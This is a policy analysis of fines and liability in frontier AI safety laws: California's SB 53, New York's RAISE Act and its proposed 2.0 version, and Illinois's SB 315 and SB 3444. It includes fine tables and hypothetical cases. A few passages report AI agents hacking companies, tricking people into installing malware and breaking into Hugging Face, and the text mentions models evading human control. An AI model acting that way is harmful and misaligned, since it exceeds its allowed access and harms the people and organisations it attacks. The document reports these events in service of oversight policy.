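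The letter treats the maximum fine as if it were the standard one. A judge has to consider severity, and a harmless clerical mistake is about the least severe violation possible. But the groups had a legitimate complaint about losing the right to correct mistakes. The July version gave developers 30 days to fix a first minor violation, and the amendments meant to answer the opposition removed that provision.

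They also complained that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. Developers can amend the report later, which partly addresses this. The initial report has to give only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that the definition of "catastrophic risk" behind the fines was vague enough to "unfairly penalize developers who are acting responsibly". The definition's casualty and damage figures are specific, but "foreseeable and material" is vague, and two competent safety teams could disagree about whether a given risk qualifies. The good-faith exception, which the legislature added within days of that analysis, reduces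 the danger for a developer whose reasonable judgment turns out to be wrong.

Among supporters, Anthropic valued the fines mainly as a way to hold every large developer to its published commitments. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said that it and several rivals already followed similar practices voluntarily, but argued that without SB 53, companies "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. For a company that intends to keep its commitments anyway, the fine matters mostly as a threat to competitors that might not. Anthropic didn't explain in the letter why $1 million would be enough to deter those competitors.

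The law firm blog Data Privacy + Security Insider, in *AI at the Frontier* (2025), called $1 million "a high ceiling" that would probably encourage compliance. That is reasonable for a late document but less convincing for a deliberate breach of a framework, because every company subject to the fine had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum for one violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

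The committee's staff described SB 53's penalties as "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047, where the cap for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for a newly trained model. They also noted that New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided on, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

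## New York's RAISE Act: the first-violation fine cut from $10 million to $1 million

When California capped fines at $1 million in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, with a cap of $10 million for a first violation. By March 2026, Hochul and the legislature had cut that cap to $1 million, matching California's. In October 2026, the bill's Senate sponsor proposed a new version that would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a first violation lasts.

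| Version | Date | Cap for a first violation | Cap for each later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | March 2025 | Tied to computing spend (possibly 5 percent) | Tied to computing spend (possibly 15 percent) |
| Bill as passed | June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| Deal at signing | December 19, 2025 | $1 million agreed, $10 million still in the signed text | $3 million agreed, $30 million still in the signed text |
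| Chapter amendment | March 27, 2026 | $1 million | $3 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | Late October 2026 | $1 million a day | $3 million a day |

### From computing spend to fixed sums

Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the original bill. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates the Assembly version to March 5, 2025, and BillTrack50's *NY S06953* dates the Senate version to March 27.

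The bill's first text seems to have set fines roughly as SB 1047 did, though the evidence comes from opponents. In a letter that spring, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition objected to "tying fines to a company's total compute spend and personnel headcount". The rates may have been 5 percent for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, but the letter doesn't give them and they remain unconfirmed.

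If they are right, the later switch to fixed sums helped the biggest spenders. The two methods give the same caps for a developer that spent $200 million on computing, since 5 percent of that is $10 million and 15 percent is $30 million. A developer that spent $1 billion would have faced a first-violation cap of $50 million under the percentages and $10 million under the fixed sums. For one that spent $100 million, the switch would have doubled that cap from $5 million to $10 million.

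The coalition argued that the formula punished "the very resources that drive AI research and development". A company with more computing power isn't necessarily more careless, but a developer would have paid nothing under the formula unless it broke the law, and it's hard to imagine a company buying fewer chips to reduce a fine it didn't expect to pay. The coalition also compared the bill to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. That is an objection to the bill's duties, so changing the size of the fine could not have answered it.

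The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had the fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025), the size of a fine would depend on the severity of the violation. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction or a declaratory judgment, which is a court's formal ruling on what the law requires.

The bill still used computing costs to decide whom it covered. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* explains that its duties fell on developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent a total of $100 million on such training, and on anyone who later bought the full intellectual-property rights to such a model. The rule for buyers would have stopped a developer from shedding its duties by selling the model to a new company.

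The bill also covered some cheap models. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called knowledge distillation, and get similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) reports that a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. This partly addressed the objection in Newsom's veto message that small models can be dangerous too, but only for developers that had already spent $100 million.

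### One set of fines signed, another agreed

A New York governor who wants changes to a bill can sign it in exchange for a promise that legislators will pass a follow-up law, called a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on December 19, 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she attached a memo listing her concerns and made her signature conditional on the amendments.

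The statute the governor signed therefore still had the June caps, although she and legislators had agreed on lower ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave the negotiated amounts as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat offenses.

Some summaries from those months mix the two versions. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, for example, combines the new revenue threshold of $500 million with the old definition of critical harm, which starts at 100 casualties, though no version of the law contained both. The writers expected the amendment to change only the coverage, the fines and the regulator, but it replaced the whole article of the law.

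The New York State Senate (2026) printed the amendment, S8828, on January 8. The second chamber passed it on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

Under the text that Hochul signed in December, the act took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, March 19, 2026. The amendment postponed that date to January 1, 2027, but she signed it eight days after the original had taken effect. Read literally, the two laws left the $10 million cap in force for those eight days. An attorney general seems unlikely to build a case on that period, since the governor and legislators had already agreed to replace the text.

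### What section 1427 punishes

The current penalty clause, section 1427 of New York's General Business Law, allows the attorney general to seek a penalty "not to exceed one million dollars for a first violation" and up to $3 million "per subsequent violation", according to the New York State Senate's text. The triggers are the same four as in SB 53: a missing or non-compliant document, a false or misleading statement, an unreported incident and a breach of the developer's own framework.

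However, New York can require more documents without passing another law. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements. If the office required a public report after each serious incident, a developer that didn't publish one would probably have failed to publish a document required under the act, and the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million.

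The office also enforces a separate requirement to register. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement naming the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contact people. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. A developer that violates this requirement faces the daily penalty of $1,000.

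Each large developer must also pay a share of the cost of running the system, and the office can recover unpaid shares. This gives the New York regulator a source of funding that California's attorney general lacks. New York's prosecutors don't obviously benefit, since the act directs the payments to the Department of Financial Services.

The daily penalty comes on top of any other penalty under the act, and the same failure might incur both. A disclosure statement is arguably a document the act requires a developer to "transmit", although the statute uses the word "file". If a court accepted that argument, a developer that operated for 100 days without registering could owe $100,000 to the office and up to $1 million in a suit by the attorney general. Otherwise, it would owe only the $100,000 and its unpaid share of the costs.

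New York opened a registration portal in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that the state might take enforcement action against companies that don't use the portal, but a spokesperson declined to give details.

### A lower fine for different duties

The maximum fine for a first violation fell by 90 percent, but the amendments also changed what counts as a violation. The June bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported. The amended act removed that ban.

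| | Bill as passed in June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50, from a single incident |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, from a single incident |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Companies that can owe the main fine | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
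| Court orders | Injunctions and declaratory judgments | None in the penalty clause |

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can substantially help someone make a virus deadlier. The company accurately publishes this result, adds the weak safeguards that its framework requires, and releases the model. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have argued that the release created an unreasonable risk, asked a judge to stop it, and sought a fine of up to $10 million. Under the amended act, the attorney general could not sue or seek any fine under section 1427, because the company told the truth and followed its framework.

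The amended act lowers the casualty figure from 100 to 50, which widens the definition that uses it, but drops the strongest duty attached to that definition. In the June bill, the figure helped to define which models a company could not release, whereas it now helps to define which risks a company has to write about.

The amendments also narrowed the reporting duty. According to Willkie's summary, the June bill defined a "safety incident" to include any event that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". If criminals stole a model that could help make a nerve agent, the developer would probably have had to report the theft even if nobody was hurt. Under the amended act, as in California, theft of a model's weights is reportable in its own right only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

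According to Mondaq's summary, the text signed in December also required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for a reader to tell easily whether the developer had followed it. The amended act requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles ten topics, but it has no equivalent test. If a framework is vague, it is harder to show that a developer violated it, which makes the fine less effective.

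The amendment broadened the law in some respects. It added a model's evasion of human control as a separate route to catastrophic risk and required quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. It also extended basic transparency and reporting duties to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, though they aren't subject to the main fine.

### The argument over the first-violation amount

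In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to the bill's "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She also wanted a law that matched California's and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted by Mondaq.

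Neither reason has much to do with the fine. Vague duties are a worse problem when the penalty is large, because a company can owe millions for misjudging what the law requires. But Hochul's amendments removed the vaguest duty, the one based on "unreasonable risk". A developer can tell much more easily whether it has published a report than whether a court will consider its model unreasonably dangerous. Because the duties were clearer, the legislature could have kept the higher fine with less risk to companies acting in good faith.

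Alignment with California's SB 53 better explains the new first-violation cap, since the two caps are the same. It doesn't explain the $3 million cap for later violations, because SB 53 has no higher tier for repeat offenders. Both New York amounts are one-tenth of those in the June bill, so the negotiators may have kept that bill's three-to-one ratio, but this is a guess based on the amounts.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that Hochul pushed the text toward SB 53 without publicly explaining the shift. This is overstated, because she did talk about a unified benchmark, but those remarks don't explain the tenfold cut in the fine. Carnegie inferred that she probably made the shift because California's approach seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

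Some circumstantial evidence supports that view. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said they had won "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Hochul also signed the bill days after President Trump issued an executive order targeting state AI laws. The order could have made it more attractive to stay close to a law another large state had already passed. Neither fact shows that lobbyists or the White House caused the cut in the fine.

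The sponsors defended the bill as a deterrent. After the Senate passed it, Gounardes (2025) argued in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that it would keep companies from having an incentive to cut corners. He compared its requirements to seatbelts and airbags. Bores emphasized that the companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required. In an interview quoted in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, he said that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". He accused the bill's industry opponents of wanting no regulation.

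Bores's argument is a fairly good defense of a high cap. A company that keeps its promises pays nothing whether the maximum is $1 million or $10 million, so the higher cap mostly affects companies that break them. But a company that broke one by honest mistake would have to trust the judge to set a low fine.

The sponsors may also have weakened their case for the larger fine. When Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) praised it as effective and said that their bill did the same "simple, crucial thing". The comparison was a sensible way to reassure Hochul that the RAISE Act was mainstream, but it also made it harder to explain why New York needed a first-violation fine ten times as large as California's.

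Critics talked more about the bill's burdens than about the fine. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) warned that the cost of recording test information might push small startups and research organizations out of the market. That seems unlikely, because the bill applied only to developers with more than $100 million in computing costs and exempted academic research by accredited colleges. Lowering the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million would also leave the cost of record-keeping unchanged.

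A more serious objection came from the libertarian Reason Foundation, whose *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. A court would have had the final say on any penalty, but a developer would have had to decide whether to release a model without knowing which risks would be judged unreasonable. Facing a fine of up to $10 million and an injunction that might keep the model off the market, some developers might have settled cases they could have won.

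On the other side, Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*, a legal analysis of the June bill, said penalties of up to $30 million gave it "meaningful deterrent power". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, argued in its newsletter that the bill's exemptions focused the legal burden on the few companies able to cause catastrophic harm. That is a reason to think those companies could bear a large fine, though the newsletter didn't argue for $10 million in particular.

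Not all developers opposed state action. TechRepublic noted that Anthropic had warned the federal process would be too slow to address current risks. That warning supports state rules in general but not any particular size of fine. In California, Anthropic had supported SB 53, while three business groups objected to its $1 million fine.

None of these statements includes a calculation to justify either $10 million or $1 million. Hochul's supporters could cite California's model, and the sponsors the size of the companies. Her preference for California's model had more influence once she made her signature conditional on changes.

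In her statement on the signing, Hochul called the result "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The sponsors also celebrated it, but Gounardes proposed strengthening it within two months of the amendment.

### An audit bill first

On May 15, 2026, Gounardes introduced S10373 in the New York State Senate. The bill would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier each year to assess whether the developer had followed its framework. The verifier would also look for passages too unclear to check, improper redactions, and public statements that didn't match its findings.

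S10373 would keep the caps at $1 million and $3 million and make breaking the verification rules a fifth ground for a fine. It would probably increase the chance of a fine more than its size. Under the current act, the attorney general has to discover a broken promise without an auditor's report. Under the bill, the attorney general's office could inspect an unredacted report by an auditor who had seen the company's internal documents, and the public could read a summary.

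Developers would choose their own verifiers until 2029, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state. A developer could never make payment depend on the result, but before 2029 it could decline to rehire a verifier that had been too critical.

By September the sponsors were asking for more than audits. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, a joint statement with legislators from Illinois and California, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They called this behavior alarming and a warning.

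### RAISE Act 2.0 and fines by the day

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0, Senate bill S10731, at the end of October 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (November 6, 2026). The original act had not yet taken effect, so they were proposing to replace its $1 million cap before anyone could be fined under it.

According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, a developer could owe up to $1 million per day for a first violation and up to $3 million per day for later ones. Suppose a developer misses the deadline for publishing its safety framework and a court treats the whole delay as one violation. The maximum fines would be:

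| | First violation, 1 day | First violation, 10 days | First violation, 30 days | Repeat violation, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current act | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| June 2025 bill | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | $1 million | $10 million | $30 million | $90 million |

For a delay of less than ten days, RAISE Act 2.0 would be more lenient than the bill the legislature passed in 2025, but at 30 days its caps would be three times as high. The daily fine would also give a developer that has missed the deadline more reason to comply quickly. Under the current act, a company already facing the full $1 million can't be fined more for the same violation, while under the new bill each extra day could add another $1 million.

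The fine's effect would depend on the size of the company. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum daily fine for a first violation would take most of that. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and would lose less than 1 percent of it.

Counting the days of a violation is harder for a false statement than for a late document, where the violation ends when the developer publishes it. If a company makes a misleading claim in a transparency report and corrects it 200 days later, the maximum fine is $200 million if the violation continues until the correction, but $1 million if it ends on the day of publication. It's also unclear when the violation ends for a skipped safety test, especially if the developer has already withdrawn the model and has no reason to run the test.

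#### Who would owe the fines

RAISE Act 2.0 would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. StateScoop describes this as a way to reach well-funded companies that haven't released a public product. A startup that raised $3 billion and spent half of it on a frontier model would be covered, even if it had so little revenue that the current act exempts it from the main fine.

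Spending is probably a better guide than revenue to whether a company is building a powerful model. But a spending test, like SB 1047's cost test, would miss a company whose only model was cheap to build but dangerous.

#### New duties behind the fines

Covered developers would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, including any use of models to speed up the development of later ones. They would also have to report a significant increase in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate research, within 72 hours. These duties address a danger that a casualty threshold doesn't cover: a company could automate most of its research without injuring anyone, but its staff might then have less time to understand each new model before building the next.

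The bill would bring back annual outside audits, this time by state-licensed examiners. Ben Snyder, director of state policy at Encode AI, which advocates AI safety legislation, told StateScoop that this was one of the bill's most important provisions. He said regulators and the public now depend mostly on what companies disclose voluntarily and on employees who speak out, sometimes losing their careers for it. He wanted examiners with enough technical knowledge to challenge a company's claims.

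Snyder's example was the investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He said the outside researchers got limited access to company information and had only a few days for their review. A licensed examiner with a legal right to see documents would be in a stronger position, although the state would first have to find enough qualified people who didn't depend on the companies for work.

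PYMNTS reports that a senior officer would also have to certify a developer's filings. This would probably help most in proving a case. A company can blame an inaccurate report on poor communication between teams, but that excuse is weaker if a named executive has vouched for the report. Certification would also give that executive a personal reason to ask questions before signing.

Other parts of the bill might cost developers more than the fines. The state's AI office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. During a large training run, such a limit could easily cost a company more than $1 million a day. The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New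 York.

These powers would restore some of what the June 2025 bill lost in the negotiations. Developers would have had to apply the June bill's ban on unreasonable risk to themselves before every release, whereas under the new bill, as StateScoop describes it, the state would have to identify the danger and intervene. DIGIT's power over computing also goes further than the June bill, because it could affect a model still in training.

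#### Reactions and status

Gounardes said it was "time to rein in the AI arms race" and that the public couldn't trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Snyder welcomed the bill and said that every major frontier company's models had taken actions they shouldn't have. He thought that competition was moving faster than the science of making the systems safe, and that the lack of a federal policy put more pressure on the states. As a supporter of such laws, he had little reason to dwell on the bill's drawbacks.

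The trade groups' earlier arguments apply more strongly to the new version. A business group that considered $1 million excessive for a paperwork error would presumably object to paying that much each day. The coalition that objected to fines based on computing power would probably object even more to a state limit on computing power.

Hochul has moved toward stronger oversight since she negotiated the fines down. In November 2026 she launched a research center at Binghamton University that will test advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review the companies' safety frameworks. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reported that she planned to explore more ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws in the coming months. That plan is well short of an endorsement of daily fines of $1 million.

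The attorney general's office announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The unit will be able to seek fines once the current act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

RAISE Act 2.0 had just been introduced when StateScoop covered it. New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislative term, so unless the legislature acts before the current term ends in December 2026, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

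## Illinois: a law that fines developers and a bill that would limit their liability

In 2026 the Illinois General Assembly considered two bills that used similar disaster thresholds for opposite purposes. SB 315, which became law in July, requires large developers to plan for disasters that meet its threshold, and it fines developers that break its rules. SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for disasters that meet its threshold. OpenAI supported both bills. Anthropic supported SB 315 and opposed SB 3444.

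### What SB 315 punishes, and from when

The caps in SB 315 match those in New York's amended RAISE Act. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes. So does the duty to have a frontier AI framework. The text that the Illinois General Assembly enacted sets these dates:

| Ground for a fine | Maximum | Duty starts |
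|---|---|---|
| Missing or non-compliant document | $1 million, then $3 million | 2027 for transparency reports and summaries of internal risk; 2028 for the framework and audit report |
| False or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | $1 million, then $3 million | 2027 |
| Unreported critical safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million | 2027 |
| No annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | 2028 |
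| Breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million | 2028 |
| No disclosure statement, or uncorrected false information in it | $1,000 a day | 2027 |

The later date for frameworks matters less because California already requires the same companies to have a framework. It's unclear whether Illinois could fine a developer in 2027 for breaking the framework that the developer wrote for California. The penalty clause covers any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and gives no date, but a court would probably hesitate to punish a breach that happened before the duty to comply began.

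The daily fine works as it does in New York, except that developers must renew the disclosure statement every year instead of every two years. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security imposes the fine.

Developers can also comply with SB 315 by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the agency has designated as equivalent. This option covers the whole act, whereas California's covers only incident reports. The federal rule must require independent audits, so developers can't use this option to avoid them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the act reserves the regulation of these models to the state, so local governments can't add stricter rules.

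### How an annual audit raises the chance of a fine

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The developer falls behind schedule and releases a model without the test in March 2028. In California, the attorney general might learn of this only if an employee came forward or an accident led to an investigation.

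In Illinois, an auditor would probably ask for the test results. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. If the auditor found that the company had skipped the test, and the auditor considered this a material deviation from the act's requirements, the report would have to describe the deviation and give the company's explanation. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and to send that copy to the attorney general.

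The attorney general would still have to sue and prove the violation, and the fine for a first violation couldn't exceed $1 million. But if the audit raised the chance of paying a fine from one in ten to one in two, the expected fine for skipping the test would be five times as high. Audits could also make the $3 million cap for repeat violations apply more often, because the state can't treat a violation as a repeat unless it knows about an earlier one.

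A company with something to hide would also risk a fine if it refused to hire an auditor, and the refusal would be easy to notice because no audit report would appear on its website. Withholding a bad report would also violate the act, which requires the company to publish it.

Some features of the audit favor the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, as developers could before 2029 under New York's proposed audit bill. It can also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

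The audit covers the framework, the transparency reports and the company's public statements. It doesn't cover the separate section on reporting incidents to the state, although violating that section can also lead to a fine. An auditor might come across an unreported incident while checking whether the company followed its own procedures, but wouldn't have to look for one.

The attorney general also has no express right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through an investigation. Developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

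### How the penalty clause changed

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill to amend the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). In May 2026 senators replaced its contents with AI legislation. Much of the new text came from SB 3312, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had introduced on February 3 under the same title. The version of SB 3312 published by the Illinois General Assembly followed California's law so closely that one clause still mentioned reporting incidents "to the State of California".

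The fine in SB 3312 was also California's. Edly-Allen's amendments to SB 315 then made it stricter:

| | SB 3312, February 3 | First amendment, May 11 | Second amendment, May 19 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cap for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Fine for missing an audit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
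| Daily fine for disclosure failures | None | None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The text of the first amendment gives no reason for the $3 million cap. Edly-Allen probably copied it from New York, where Hochul had signed the same scale of fines into law about six weeks earlier. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the second in the table, also added the clause that bars private lawsuits under the act.

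That amendment contained an exemption that was later dropped. It said that if an unrelated company modified a frontier model, the original developer would not count as the developer of the modified version. Without the exemption, a company that lets others download and change its models may find it harder to argue that someone else is responsible for reporting an incident involving a modified version.

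The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

A stricter bill before the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have banned large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Anthropic reportedly backed it. The bill defined catastrophic risk using the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the threshold would have helped determine which models a company could release. The attorney general could have inspected the unredacted audit report, and auditors would have had to identify passages in a safety plan that were too vague to check. Yet the bill capped fines at only $1 million per violation, even for releasing a banned model.

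An earlier Illinois House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, had also proposed annual audits.

#### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

The Daily Herald reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315 as it went through the legislature. Their earlier positions suggest why. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 partly because it feared that competition would push companies to abandon voluntary safety practices, and a third state law makes abandoning them harder. OpenAI had complained that year about inconsistent state rules, and SB 315 mostly repeats the California and New York laws, so it adds relatively little work for a company that already complies with them.

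The low fines may have made support easier, but they can't fully explain it, because both companies also accepted annual audits, which California legislators had removed from SB 53 in response to opposition.

At the signing, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, whose office will enforce the act, said of the fines that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. He called the law a beginning. Governor Pritzker presented it as a response to inaction in Washington. Dougherty reported that Pritzker said the alternative was to let a few companies "evade accountability" and leave ordinary people with the costs.

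### What SB 3444 would protect

SB 3444 would leave some of those costs with the victims. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the bill on February 4, 2026. Cutinello, who covered a Senate hearing on it for The Daily Line, described it as an OpenAI initiative. PPC Land (2026) called this a change of strategy for OpenAI, because the company had until then mostly opposed restrictive bills.

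The bill's term for a large enough disaster is "critical harm". A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. This must have happened in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it, as long as the crime is one that requires intent, recklessness or negligence.

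Quartz (2026) listed the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but the bill also requires the casualties or the damage. So if terrorists used a model to make a nerve agent and killed five people, the victims' families could still sue the developer.

The definition resembles the one in SB 315, but a broad definition in SB 3444 gives developers more protection rather than more risks to manage. SB 315 counts only harm from a single incident, and SB 3444 has no such limit. If a model committed 2,000 separate frauds of $1 million each, SB 315 might not cover them, but under SB 3444 the developer could add up the losses to $2 billion and argue that none of the victims could sue.

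The bill would protect a developer from liability only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and it met the bill's conditions on its safety protocol and transparency report. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a company might lose the protection if it released a model after its own staff had warned of a specific danger. It would probably still be protected if it failed to notice a danger that competent testers would have found, because that is negligence. Most lawsuits over accidents are based on negligence, so the bill would take away the claim victims are most likely to be able to prove.

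The document requirements are fairly easy to meet. The protocol must summarize the developer's testing, thresholds, safeguards and security, but the bill sets no standard for how good they must be. The developer has to follow the protocol only until the model's release, so it could promise to monitor the model for misuse, stop a month after launch, and still be protected unless a court found this reckless. It wouldn't need new documents for a model it didn't reasonably expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

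A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a US federal agency evaluate its models. Following another state's substantially similar framework would also be enough. A developer that chose the European or federal option would count as having "complied with subsection (a)", which also contains the exception for intent and recklessness. Because of this loose drafting, a reckless developer could argue that its agreement protected it too, though a court would probably read the provision as replacing only the conditions about documents.

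### A nerve-agent attack with and without the bill

Suppose a small group uses a frontier model to help make a nerve agent and releases it in a Chicago train station. The attack kills 120 people, seriously injures 180 and contaminates nearby buildings. The developer published and followed its protocol, but its testers carelessly missed an easy way around the model's safeguards. A court values the losses at $5 million per death, $1 million per serious injury and $220 million in property damage, for a total of $1 billion. (All these figures are invented.)

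The table shows what each group could recover from the developer. In the last column, the company's managers knew about the weakness before release and ignored it.

| Who recovers | Without SB 3444 | With SB 3444, careless developer | With SB 3444, reckless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of the dead | Up to $600 million | Nothing | Up to $600 million |
| Seriously injured survivors | Up to $180 million | Nothing | Up to $180 million |
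| Owners of the buildings | Up to $220 million | Possibly up to $220 million | Up to $220 million |
| The state, through a fine under SB 315 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, if there was one | The same | The same |

Even without SB 3444, the victims might recover less or nothing, because they would have to prove negligence and the developer would blame the terrorists. The terrorists would be liable in every case, but they're unlikely to have $1 billion. If the bill were in force and the developer had been careless, the victims, their insurers and public programs would therefore bear most of the $780 million in losses from deaths and injuries.

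Under the bill, casualties count as a critical harm once there are 100, and property damage counts once it reaches $1 billion. The $220 million in damage is not a critical harm on its own, so a court reading the text literally could let the building owners sue while dismissing the families' claims. A court might instead treat the attack as a single critical harm and dismiss both groups' claims.

The threshold would also give lawyers strange incentives. If the attack killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody else, the careless developer could owe the families $495 million, but with one more death it could owe them nothing. Near the threshold, the developer's lawyers would want to show that more people had been seriously injured, and the victims' lawyers would want to show that fewer had.

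### The argument over the shield

OpenAI argued for the bill mainly on grounds of consistency. Quartz quoted Niedermeyer, speaking for the company, warning of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill fits that argument because it accepts European, federal and other states' safety rules and would cease to apply if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. But a liability shield in Illinois law wouldn't necessarily protect a developer from a lawsuit in Indiana under Indiana law. Unless other states passed the same shield, the bill would add a difference between state laws.

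The bill's supporters could also have argued that it gives developers a strong reason to write and follow a protocol. In the nerve-agent case, doing so would save the careless developer up to $780 million, while the maximum fine for a first breach of its framework under SB 315 is $1 million. But a poor protocol would protect a developer as much as a good one, as long as having it wasn't reckless.

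Anthropic publicly opposed the bill in April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026). "All liability" is an exaggeration, because victims could still sue over smaller disasters and reckless conduct. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that Anthropic was also working privately to change or stop the bill. It contrasted SB 3444 with the California law that Anthropic had backed, which neither created nor removed liability for developers.

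Anthropic's position was consistent with its 2024 proposal for SB 1047 that developers share liability if weaknesses in their safety protocols contributed to a catastrophe. Under SB 3444, a developer could escape liability in that situation.

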